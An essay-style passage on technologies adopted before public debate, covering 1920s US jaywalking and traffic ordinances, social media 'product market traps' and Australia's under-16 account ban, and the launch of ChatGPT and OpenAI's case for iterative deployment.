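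Drivers insulted people who crossed the street where they pleased by calling them "jaywalkers". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a 1911 cartoon in Kansas City had used "jay walker" for someone who got in other pedestrians' way on the sidewalk. *The New York Times* objected in 1915 that it was "a truly shocking name", but city safety campaigns spread it. In Syracuse, a man dressed as Santa Claus shouted it at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. Boy Scouts in several cities handed out cards telling people they had been jaywalking and what that meant. At a New York safety parade, a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown who played the jaywalker.

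Pedestrians tried to answer "jaywalker" with "jay driver". In 1922, the American Automobile Association ran a contest for a word to describe bad motorists and paid $25 for "flivverboob". Neither term lasted. Norton thinks "jay driver" failed partly because it had no powerful sponsor and partly because nobody thought of a man in command of a fast machine as a "jay", or bumpkin.

After Cincinnati, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, also gave newspapers forms for recording accidents. It collected the completed forms, decided who had been at fault and sent its statistics back to the papers. Before the first forms arrived, George Graham, who ran the scheme, said that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that blaming jaywalking for 70 to 90% of accidents had become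 fashionable.

Norton found the word in 124 articles in five large newspapers in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922. This is good evidence that the word spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the forms caused the change, because deaths were also rising and safety campaigns were using the word anyway.

By the late 1920s AAA was the leading provider of classroom safety material, and teachers used peer disapproval to enforce the lessons. In Detroit, 1,300 schoolchildren watched a jury of pupils convict a twelve-year-old of jaywalking. The child had to wash blackboards for a week.

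Traffic engineers were harder to win over. Chambers of commerce had hired them to relieve congestion, and they judged vehicles by how efficiently they used street space. Parked and half-empty cars used it poorly. In *What Are Streets For?* (2008), Norton describes how motordom shifted the debate from efficiency to freedom. It argued that people who bought cars were also demanding room to drive them, and that experts had no business overruling the market. Studebaker then endowed the country's first national institute of traffic engineering and made McClintock its director.

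### The Los Angeles ordinance of January 1925

McClintock had earned Studebaker's gratitude in Los Angeles. Paul Hoffman, the most successful Studebaker dealer in the country, led the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, a private association of businessmen despite its official-sounding name. In July 1924 he hired McClintock, a former English teacher who was writing a Harvard thesis on city traffic, to draft a new ordinance. Hoffman said in a 1956 speech, "I claim no altruism whatsoever for that early interest" (quoted in Norton, Planetizen, 2024).

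The city council adopted the draft with some changes, and it took effect on 24 January 1925. In business districts, pedestrians could cross only at crosswalks and had to obey signals. Where there was no signal, they could raise a hand to make drivers stop. Streetsblog USA's *Why Americans Don't Walk* (2025) points out that the public had not asked for the law and that the city held no referendum on it.

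Pedestrians in Los Angeles had ignored earlier rules against jaywalking. This time E. B. Lefferts of the Automobile Club of Southern California arranged months of publicity, including nightly talks on every local radio station in the week before enforcement began. He advised the police to whistle at offenders instead of fining them, because ridicule in front of a crowd worked better. Whistling also kept most cases away from judges, who might have upheld pedestrians' older rights. The club also proposed a bond issue for tunnels under roads near schools, and voters approved it.

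The tunnels protected children, but the ordinance did not make the city safer at first. Drivers killed more people in Los Angeles in the ordinance's first seven months or so than in the same period a year earlier. Raising a hand to stop traffic also failed, because pedestrians did not believe that cars would stop.

A committee led by a Cadillac salesman based a national model on the ordinance in 1927 and 1928, but left out the raised-hand provision. The US Department of Commerce issued the model under its own name. By late 1930, 23 cities outside California had adopted at least part of it, and New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had written versions into state law.

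### Two readings of the public's choice

Norton writes that the new street was not "the choice of a democratic majority". He also argues that motordom could not turn to democratic processes for relief, since pedestrians far outnumbered drivers. The Cincinnati vote contradicts the second claim. The car's defenders won by more than six to one, although car ownership in the city was still far from universal. Owners may have been more likely to vote than non-owners, but it is hard to believe they cast nearly all of the 92,427 votes. Many people who walked or took the streetcar must have voted against the speed governor.

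They had some reason to, since many hoped to buy a car and others worked for firms that depended on motor traffic. Police chiefs who favoured governors suggested an average limit of about 35 miles an hour, but the ballot offered only a governor set at 25 or none at all. No one asked Cincinnati's voters whether drivers should have priority over pedestrians. Other cities and states later settled that question using a text that car salesmen had commissioned and revised.

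Some evidence also supports the view that money and car ownership had already settled the matter, though the campaign accounts are not the best evidence for it. Opponents of the Cincinnati ordinance warned that it would build "a wall around the city", because visitors could not drive in without a speed governor on their cars. That argument was persuasive only because so many people elsewhere already had cars. A city that acted alone would lose shoppers and trade to its neighbours, whereas a state or national rule would have spread the cost. Car adoption elsewhere had therefore made it more expensive for Cincinnati to restrict cars.

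On 10 April 1920, the Los Angeles city council banned downtown parking, reasoning that 90% of people entering the district came by streetcar, according to Neatorama's *From Chaos to Order* (2020). Business fell by as much as 40% in the first days, in Bunk's account of Virginia Scharff's research on women and cars. The film actress Clara Kimball Young helped lead a motorcade of protest, and the council gave in within weeks (Los Angeles Times, 2021). The early drop may exaggerate the ban's lasting effect, but if both figures are roughly right, the tenth or so of visitors who did not come by streetcar included many of the shops' best customers. Restricting a technology can hurt business long before most people own it, if the early owners have money to spend.

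Historians who give most weight to consumer demand point to such episodes. John Rae wrote of Americans' "love affair with the motor vehicle", and Scott Bottles concluded that in Los Angeles "the public decided" to make driving easier as an alternative to mass transit. Bottles's *Bad Rail Service Began L.A.'s Auto Obsession* (1987) attributes the car's popularity to poor rail service and rejects the belief that a conspiracy destroyed the railways. Metro Library's *The rise of cars in Los Angeles* records that the number of registered vehicles there quadrupled between 1914 and 1922. Publicity after 1923 can't explain those purchases, which came before Hoffman's commission hired McClintock.

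Clay McShane and Mark Foster give city planners a larger role. Many planners wanted to spread out crowded cities and saw the car as the way to do it, whatever most residents preferred. Their work fits Norton's emphasis on organised groups, but it also suggests that motordom had willing allies. Cities had also begun restricting pedestrians without a national campaign. In *Walk*, an interview with Hill (2025), Norton mentions a jaywalking law that Kansas City police were enforcing in 1912, and Cincinnati's rules of 1917 came six years before the vote that alarmed the industry.

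Demand explains why so many cars arrived, but not who had to give way to them. Norton's evidence on the second question is stronger, because the drafts, records of the payments and Hoffman's own statement survive. His account of public opinion is weaker. Many pedestrians probably left the roadway for fear of being hit, and would have done so even if nobody had ever called them jaywalkers. Norton accepts that the danger cars posed was the motorist's most persuasive claim to the road. He also admits he cannot prove that car advertising determined the editorial line of sympathetic newspapers such as the *Cincinnati Enquirer*.

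### Roads, parking and the loss of the streetcar

In 1925 a city council could have repealed a traffic ordinance with little disruption. Most city families still had no car in 1930, and streetcar lines reached well into the suburbs. The construction that followed these ordinances made them hard to reverse.

Streetcars suffered first because they shared the roadway with cars. A car on the tracks delayed everyone in the streetcar behind it, and the delays gave passengers a reason to start driving. Elkind notes that during the 1920 parking ban, Los Angeles streetcars avoided traffic delays that sometimes reached an hour.

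We cannot infer from car sales alone what kind of city people wanted, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a trip takes 30 minutes by streetcar and 20 by car when nobody else drives. For every 10% of travellers who drive, a car trip takes 3 minutes longer and a streetcar trip 4 minutes longer, because traffic blocks the tracks and the company cuts services as it loses fares. Driving is then faster than taking the streetcar, whatever other people do. But if everyone therefore drives, the trip takes 50 minutes, compared with 30 when everyone took the streetcar. Real drivers also gained privacy and freedom from timetables, so some would have accepted the longer trip. A vote on whether to keep cars off the tracks could have shown how many.

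Most historians think GM and its partners only hastened the end of streetcar lines that were already losing money, according to Planetizen's *The Inevitable Rise of the Auto and Fall of the Streetcar*. The best-known explanation is that these companies caused the streetcar's disappearance by buying up transit companies and replacing the streetcars with buses. In 1949, a court convicted GM and several suppliers over their dealings with one such transit company, National City Lines, and GM paid a $5,000 fine. George Hilton, a historian of electric railways, told Congress that parts of the report behind the conspiracy theory were too simplified to take seriously, as *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars* recounts.

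Public policy also contributed to the streetcar's decline. The American Conservative's *Debunking the Los Angeles Streetcar Myth* attributes the decline to a mixture of policy and consumer choice, while a reply in the same magazine, *An Alternative Narrative to the Los Angeles Streetcar Myth*, puts regulation and the pursuit of private advantage first. For some four decades after 1930, governments treated urban transport mainly as a job for highway engineers. Norton writes that until the 1960s, state and federal policy recognised almost no urban transport projects except highways as a public responsibility. Streetcar companies had to rely mostly on fares, while taxpayers helped to build roads for their competitors.

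Parking changed the shape of cities. Many cities required new businesses to provide parking lots, which pushed buildings further apart and made walking between them less practical. Older districts had to compete with suburban shopping centres that had ample parking. Mid-century downtowns tore down dilapidated buildings to make room for cars, as Ben-Joseph describes in *From Chaos to Order*, and so lost places that people might have walked to.

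Suburbs made dependence on cars more lasting. A family that bought a house miles from the nearest shop or railway needed a car, and often two. Once the streetcars had gone, even people who could hardly afford a car often had to buy one. All five mechanisms of lock-in were now operating, but location was perhaps the strongest, because houses last far longer than cars and a city cannot move them closer together.

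Some parts of the system are therefore much harder to reverse than others. California decriminalised some kinds of jaywalking with a single law in 2022. Los Angeles is spending heavily to rebuild much of the rail network it once had, while trying to fit denser housing into districts that developers laid out for drivers.

### The Dutch reversal

By 1970, Dutch laws and engineering standards also gave drivers priority on most urban streets. Norton told Hill that over the next twenty years the Dutch cancelled or reversed that priority on a very large fraction of them.

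In the Netherlands, traffic was killing more than 3,000 people a year in the early 1970s, and angry campaigners formed a group called Stop de Kindermoord ("stop the child murder"), a phrase that could have appeared in an American newspaper of 1923. The 1973 oil crisis gave the government another reason to discourage driving. In 1976 Dutch law recognised the *woonerf*, a residential street where people may walk and play across the full width and drivers must keep to about walking pace. Planters, bends and narrow openings made it awkward to drive any faster, so enforcement did not depend on police being present.

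Dutch car ownership kept rising during these years. The country changed how people could use cars, town by town, without trying to get rid of them. Many residents still cycled, and most towns were still compact enough for people to reach shops and schools without driving, so changing the layout of an existing street could make an immediate difference.

Norton answers the objection that the Netherlands is too small to be a model by comparing it to two New Jerseys, with similar area, density, climate and income. The comparison shows that size is not a good excuse, but it is less relevant to a suburb where the nearest shop is several miles away, because slowing traffic there would not give anyone a useful place to walk. Norton names Hoboken, New Jersey, among the few American successes, but unlike such suburbs, it is an old, densely built city with a railway terminal.

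## Social media and the attempt to restrict it afterwards

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. According to the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), social media had 5.24 billion active users by late 2025, and a typical user spent more than two hours a day on it. Australia was the first country to ban under-16s from holding accounts, and its ban took effect on 10 December 2025, more than 19 years after Facebook opened to 13-year-olds.

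### Laws older than the platforms

American platforms developed under two laws that Congress passed before Facebook, YouTube or TikTok existed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Congress had bulletin boards and early internet providers in mind. This protection let a small company host millions of posts without checking each one, and courts later applied it to services that used algorithms to choose what each person saw.

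The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. It has little to do with how a product affects the child. A site meant for a general audience has this duty only if it actually knows that a user is under 13, so a company that asked for a birth date and accepted the answer usually avoided liability. The big platforms set their minimum age at 13 and accepted the birth dates users gave. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned eight services about the first half of 2024 and found that a child under 13 could open an account fairly easily because many of the services still relied on self-declared age, according to a release from Medianet (2025).

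Legislators discussed children's safety early on. In July 2006, two months before Facebook opened to the general public, the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made many schools and libraries block social networking sites. The bill did not pass the Senate. Its supporters worried about adults who used the sites to find children. They gave little attention to how the sites held a child's interest, and could hardly have given it more, since endless feeds and personalised recommendations were still rare.

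Congress turned to the design of the products about fifteen years later. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, told a Senate committee about internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Facebook then had nearly 3 billion monthly users. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

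### Adoption as a form of consent

Defenders of releasing first can argue that no debate was necessary because people consented by choosing to open an account. Users had seen the actual product when they joined, whereas a legislature voting in 2004 would have had to guess what it would be like. Users choose again every time they open the app, and they can quit the same day without paying anything. A public vote beforehand would also have let people with no interest in the product deny it to those who wanted it.

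The amounts people want in exchange for leaving social media support this view. In a 2020 study by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, the median user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. That is a lot for a free service, and economists would normally take it to mean that users benefit greatly.

An older argument about government shows where the defence is weak. John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a state's authority by living in its territory. David Hume replied in 1748 that this was like saying a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying is good evidence of consent only if leaving is a reasonable option. A social media user can leave much more easily than Hume's passenger, but loses the platform's connection to everyone who stays.

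### What students would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of product market traps, which they define as markets in which many users would prefer that the product did not exist but use it because others do.

Suppose other people use a platform. Let *u*₁ be what using it is worth to someone and *u*₀ what staying off it is worth, both measured against a world where nobody has the platform, which counts as zero. Economists usually assume that *u*₀ is also zero, because a product should not affect people who don't use it. But if *u*₀ is negative, *u*₁ can be greater than *u*₀ and still be negative. The person is then in a trap, because they will join even though they would be better off if nobody had the platform.

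The researchers recruited American undergraduates through a survey company, College Pulse, in the summer of 2023. They dropped students who failed attention checks or twice disagreed with what their own answers implied. That left 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users. A separate group of 235 users and 25 non-users answered questions about Instagram, and 272 students answered the same questions about map apps, for comparison.

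People may answer carelessly when asked what a free app is worth to them, so the researchers used real payments. A student saw an offer, say $100, to deactivate TikTok for four weeks, and accepted or refused. The next offer was lower after an acceptance and higher after a refusal, until the minimum the student would accept was known to within $20. Students knew that a computer would generate the real offer. Those selected for the study would receive that full offer for deactivating if their minimum was below it, and nothing if their minimum was above it. Students therefore had nothing to gain by exaggerating. A student who would leave for $50 but claimed to need $90 would get no more from a $100 offer and would miss out on a $70 offer.

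Each user priced three situations:

1. The student leaves, and everyone else at the university stays.
2. The student leaves after the researchers have asked all the other participating students at the university to leave for money.
3. One student, picked at random, decides whether all participating students leave together or all stay. The researchers pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so the choice should not cost them anything.

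In the third situation, students who wanted everyone to leave then said how much money they would give up to make it happen.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average price for leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Average price after others had also been asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Average price for everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
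| Share who wanted everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

These averages imply a value for being left out. For TikTok users, *u*₁ − *u*₀ is $55 and *u*₁ is −$24, so *u*₀ is about −$79. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user lost $24 by being on it, but would have lost $79 by being the only one off it. The same subtraction gives −$53 for Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues measured the value directly for non-users, who would pay an average of $65 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram. Users and non-users are different people, so the figures need not match, but they are of a similar size.

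On average, students valued the existence of map apps, and only 5% would have preferred a world without them, so map apps produced no trap. A general dislike of phones or large technology companies therefore cannot explain much of the result.

The researchers also asked users who would prefer a world without a platform why they stayed on it. Fear of missing out was the most common answer, given by 76% of the Instagram group and 40% of the TikTok group. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, which weakens the argument from consent in a different way, because people may use a product more than they think they should, whatever their friends do. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in *Digital addiction* that many people report spending more time on social media than they would like. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026) reports their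 estimate that addiction drives about a third of use.

### Limits of the experiment

The students who took part probably liked social media less than other students. Only 57% of the TikTok users who began the survey, and 46% of the Instagram users, agreed to join a study that might ask them to deactivate their accounts. Among Instagram users who agreed, 57% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still a large share of users but no longer a majority.

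The researchers never carried out a mass deactivation. They had promised one only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and College Pulse had signed up an average of about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that their wording came close to deception. Students in the Instagram survey thought there was a 45% chance that the deactivation would happen, and those who thought it more likely gave answers at least as negative as the rest, which makes it harder to argue that students answered carelessly because nothing was at stake. But all of them were predicting how they would feel on a campus without TikTok, which none of them had experienced since becoming users.

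The four-week limit seems a more serious problem. While 60% of TikTok users wanted a shared break from it, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some students may have been valuing a month off with all their friends rather than the absence of TikTok. Among Instagram users, however, 46% wanted the break and 57% preferred a world without the platform. The size of the trap therefore depends a lot on the question asked. The estimate for Instagram is weak anyway, because its median user valued keeping it at $10.

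The experiment shows that using a platform doesn't imply approving of it. A student who demands $55 to leave TikTok may have joined only because everyone else had. But the experiment doesn't show that people would have refused these products if asked first. In a vote on a four-week shutdown, the study's users would have chosen to shut down TikTok by 60 to 40 and to keep Instagram by 54 to 46. A vote in 2006 might have gone differently, because Bursztyn and colleagues expect a platform's early users to be mostly people who benefit from it. The trapped users join later, so a trap may be hard to see while it would still be easy to prevent.

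As the second price in the table shows, most TikTok users still wanted to be paid to leave after everyone else had been asked to. So if a group of friends all agreed to quit, many would be tempted to go back, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by breaking the agreement whatever the others do. A promise among friends, or among the parents of a school class, may not hold unless somebody enforces it. Bursztyn and colleagues also recommend restricting features that mainly make life worse for people without an account. That would reduce the pressure to join without taking the product away from people who like it.

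### The dispute over harm to adolescents

Researchers still disagree about whether social media damages adolescents' mental health, which is a separate question from whether it traps its users. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* in 2024 that hundreds of researchers had looked for such large effects and had mostly found no effects, small ones or mixed ones. Young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, which would produce a correlation even if the platforms did them no harm.

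In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, which corresponds to a small correlation of about 0.06.

Experiments avoid the problem that people who choose to use social media may differ from those who don't. In the 2020 Facebook study by Allcott and colleagues, adults paid to stay off the platform for four weeks became slightly happier, but their friends stayed on it. If part of the harm comes from other people's use, a person who quits alone is still exposed to it. Comparing heavy and light users in the same school would not detect this harm either, because both groups are exposed. Both kinds of study could therefore find small effects even if a platform's arrival had made the whole school unhappier.

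Facebook opened to one college after another between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this staggered rollout to compare students' mental health at colleges that already had Facebook with that at colleges still waiting for it. Mental health worsened when Facebook arrived, apparently because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. The students were older than the children in the present debate, and early Facebook was a much simpler product, so the result does not apply directly to twelve-year-olds on TikTok.

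Facebook expanded through the colleges in stages, but nobody outside the company had a say in whether it moved from one stage to the next. Colleges were already surveying their students' health, yet no one was responsible for checking the results before Facebook opened to the next group. The analysis of those surveys appeared when the platform was eighteen years old.

Overall, the evidence supports a modest average harm better than it supports either no harm or the claim that social media is the main cause of teenage mental illness. A minority of teenagers could still be seriously harmed. A modest average harm also makes it difficult to prove what caused a particular child's illness, as American plaintiffs now have to do.

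### Lawsuits in place of rules

There was no new federal rule on design, so families, school districts and states went to court. Many earlier suits over what users posted had failed because of Section 230. The new suits instead challenged features the companies had built, such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. The judge in the main California proceedings allowed those claims to go to a jury.

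In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In the same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. The companies rejected both findings.

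The lawsuits achieved some things that Congress had not. They forced the companies to hand over internal documents and put their executives under oath, and jurors heard weeks of evidence from both sides. But a lawsuit can begin only after someone has been hurt. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether two companies had injured one woman. It could not decide which features a platform may offer to children, and the millions of other people who use those features had no part in the case.

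Large enough damages can still push companies to change their products. The New Mexico penalty was less than Meta's average daily revenue in 2024, which was about $450 million. But thousands of similar claims were pending, and the total could eventually matter more to the companies than any one verdict. The public has no say in whether a company responds by redesigning its product or just setting money aside for settlements.

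### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia's Parliament passed a general rule in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill. The public had roughly a day to write to the Senate committee examining it, and about 15,000 submissions arrived. Twenty years of social media use had not ensured a careful debate about restricting it either.

The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. eSafety considers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick to be covered. Children and parents face no penalty. Companies initially faced fines of up to A$49.5 million, and EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) gives the maximum in eSafety's current guidance as A$109.2 million. The ban covers only accounts, so a child may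 still watch YouTube without logging in.

In theory, the ban is a good remedy for a product market trap because it applies to a whole age group at once, so a parent can refuse a twelve-year-old an account without making that child the exception. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a study by the regulator itself, eSafety, tested whether this was happening. It surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with one parent, in November and December 2025, just before the ban took effect. It resurveyed about a quarter of them in March and April 2026. The results below come from the 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both times, and from their parents.

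| | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child says most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child says kids without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent feels pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
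| Parent does not know the child has used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About one in five of the accounts had gone, but use had hardly changed. Much of the difference comes from children who watch without logging in or borrow someone else's account. The share of children who thought most of their peers used social media fell by 11 percentage points, while actual use fell by only 4. If fear of missing out keeps children on the platforms, the fall in perceived use is the study's most encouraging result, though it may partly reflect the publicity around the ban.

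Children who still had accounts had mostly kept them without much trickery. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had judged their age wrongly. 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. Few used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, or got help from their parents. The ban had failed mostly because platforms did not enforce it effectively, so it had not yet tested whether children would accept it.

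The study also found some of the side effects that critics had predicted. Children used messaging services and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which the ban did not then cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. More parents were unaware of what their children were doing, so surveys of parents will probably overstate the ban's effectiveness. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities, and 65% thought the ban had not affected them at all. These answers can't settle the dispute over harm, because so few of the children had stopped using the platforms.

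Nearly all Australian children became subject to the ban on the same day, so the study had no comparison group. The children were a few months older the second time they were asked, and older children are more likely to have accounts, which would hide part of the ban's effect. Some may not have wanted to tell a government regulator about an account they were not supposed to have, which would exaggerate the effect. eSafety was also assessing a law that it enforces, although Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report.

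Independent researchers led from the University of Newcastle in Australia reached much the same conclusion in a study published in the *British Medical Journal*. They followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the ban until three months after it. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds of the adolescents had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or supply a photograph. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's.

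This study included older teenagers, who provide a rough comparison because the ban did not affect them. Daily use rose among those over 16, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds. This is consistent with the ban having a small effect on 14- and 15-year-olds, but the differences may be due to chance. If the 408 people were divided equally, each group would have 136, and a percentage based on 136 people can easily be wrong by eight points either way.

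The government had been publicising better figures. In June, The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) quoted eSafety research in which account ownership had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3%, and reported that platforms had restricted more than five million accounts. The July study, which compared the same children's answers before and after the restrictions, found a drop of only 20%. Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, so the five million must include many duplicate or unused accounts.

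The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia's social media ban* (2026) reported that Meta had removed more than 1.5 million accounts it judged to belong to under-16s by the ban's first anniversary, but that large numbers of children were still believed to be on social media. Removals are a poor measure of success because a child can open another account in minutes. eSafety scheduled its next large survey for November and December 2026.

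### Enforcement, the High Court and the countries that followed

Australia could still make the ban stricter. In March 2026, eSafety named Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube as platforms it might take action against, and the communications minister later said she expected it to take them to court. To win, the regulator has to show that a company's precautions were inadequate, and a count of underage users is not enough. Enforcing the ban is harder now than it would have been at the start, because these companies have years of accounts with unverified birth dates and may have to check adults' ages as well to find the children. A platform that had checked ages from its first day would now have to check only new users. But reliable age estimation did not exist in 2006, so an early rule would also have had drawbacks.

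The law also faces a constitutional challenge. On 3 and 4 November 2026 the High Court heard cases brought by Reddit and by the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). Both say the ban interferes with the freedom of political communication that the court has found implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit's lawyer called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*). Government lawyers answered that children need the protection because their brains are still developing (Associated Press, 2026, *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed*).

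The challengers can make their argument only because social media was widely adopted first. In 2006 few people would have said that a fifteen-year-old needed an account on a photo-sharing site to take part in politics. So much political discussion now happens on these platforms that barring teenagers from them may restrict speech in a way that a ban at the start would not have.

About 68% of parents at least somewhat supported Australia's under-16 social media ban both before it began and three months later, although by then many must have noticed that it was not working well. eSafety had not yet asked children for their views. Pursuit's *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents* describes a statement against the law signed by more than 140 academics. They accept that social media does harm, but want platforms to make their products less addictive instead of excluding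 children. Their proposal would also help sixteen-year-olds and adults, whom the ban does not help.

By late June 2026, when researchers had only three months of data, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had moved towards similar laws, Xinhua reported. Australia's law requires an independent review within two years of the ban's start, and eSafety plans to survey the same families until the end of 2027. The law has no sunset clause, so whatever the review finds, the ban will continue unless Parliament votes to change it.

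## AI chatbots since November 2022

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. At its developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people in the world. Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34% of American adults had tried ChatGPT, as had 58% of those under 30.

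### The launch as a research preview

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a free "research preview" that would help the company learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes followed harmful instructions. It asked users to report problems, especially "novel risks", and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

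Few people had a say in ChatGPT's launch. Helen Toner, then a member of the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI, later said the board had learned of it on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), many employees did not notice the launch, including some who worked on safety. Other employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

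Unlike Uber, OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have planned a fait accompli. But the preview had no limit on the number of users and no set date for deciding whether to continue it. Two months later, OpenAI began selling subscriptions.

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023. The number rose from 500 million in March 2025 to 800 million that October, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. It reached 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News. In July 2026 The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion, seven months behind OpenAI's target. All these figures come from OpenAI. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI counted just over 50 million subscribers, or about one user in 18.

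### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI set out its reasons most fully in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published three months after the launch. The company defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan well without experience of real systems. It said that releasing gradually stronger systems would give people time to try the technology, adapt the economy, pass laws and work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low".

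OpenAI had some evidence for this. It had let outside developers use its models since June 2020, and it reported in an earlier post on misuse that abuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Sam Altman, the chief executive, repeated the argument in *Three Observations*, writing that launching "early and often" gives society and the technology time to develop together. OpenAI's chief futurist has called deciding what risk is acceptable a "negotiation with society as a whole".

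Collingridge would have recognised only one half of this argument, that releasing a product to everyone teaches people about it. Each release also makes the product more expensive to withdraw, because it brings more users, more investment and more businesses that depend on the product. Withdrawing a particular model may become expensive even if the model can do little damage.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, but says it can work well only when a company also uses it to learn when to stop. He also objects that OpenAI considers only the direct effects of a release. He argues that ChatGPT set off far greater spending on AI, and that releasing each model as soon as it is ready encourages rivals to do the same.

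OpenAI has not ruled out stopping deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said it would significantly change its plans if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, and called for public consultation on major decisions. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it added that it might limit some future systems to trusted users. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, regards the staged release of an earlier model, GPT-2, as an early case of iterative deployment. OpenAI's later plan, *Built for broad benefit*, favours an organisation that could help the world slow AI development when needed. But neither *Planning for AGI and beyond* nor the 2025 statement gives anyone outside the company the power to block a release.

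### Whether the public became test subjects

Critics say OpenAI used the public as test subjects. This is hard to dismiss because OpenAI itself described ChatGPT as a research preview that would reveal risks the company did not yet know about. A medical trial has informed volunteers, a limited number of participants and usually an outside committee that can stop it. ChatGPT's users volunteered, and OpenAI had told them about some of the chatbot's faults, but the preview had no limit on participants and no outside committee that could stop it.

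The argument from consent is weaker for people who never opened an account. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) point to people who appear in fake sexual images and to freelance writers and illustrators, who began getting less work soon after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had also trained its models on text about people who had never heard of the company.

On the whole, ChatGPT's release started public debate rather than pre-empting it. Developers had already been able to use OpenAI's language models for more than two years, but few legislators had paid attention. Within four months of the launch, a European regulator had blocked ChatGPT, and thousands of people had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of stronger systems for six months. Parliaments would probably not have held a serious debate on chatbots in 2022 if their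 members had never used one.

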